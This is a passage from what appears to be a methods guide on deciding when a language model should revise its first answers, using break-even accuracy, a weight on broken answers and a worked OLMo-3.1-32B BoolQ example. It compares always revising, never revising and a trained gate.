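2. **Compare p with the break-even accuracy, F/(F + B).** If p is higher, revising every answer will lower accuracy. If the intervals are too wide to tell, collect more questions or keep the first answers for now.
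3. **Set the weight on breaks.** Decide how many fixes would make up for one broken answer, call that number λ, and replace the break-even accuracy with F/(F + λB). OLMo-3.1-32B started at 85.8% on BoolQ. Its break-even accuracy is 93.6% with λ = 1 but 82.9% with λ = 3, so revision would help in the first case and do harm in the second. Then subtract the cost of the extra computation.
4. **Keep, revise or gate.** If always revising has a positive value after these costs, use it as the policy to beat, and otherwise use keeping. Train a gate only if there are enough labelled fixes and breaks to learn from, and adopt it only if it beats both simpler policies on new questions.
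5. **If no policy gains enough, look for better evidence.** Add a test, a tool, a reference or a different reviewer, or train the model on both good and bad reasons to change. This creates a new procedure, so measure both of its rates from the beginning. Do the same whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.
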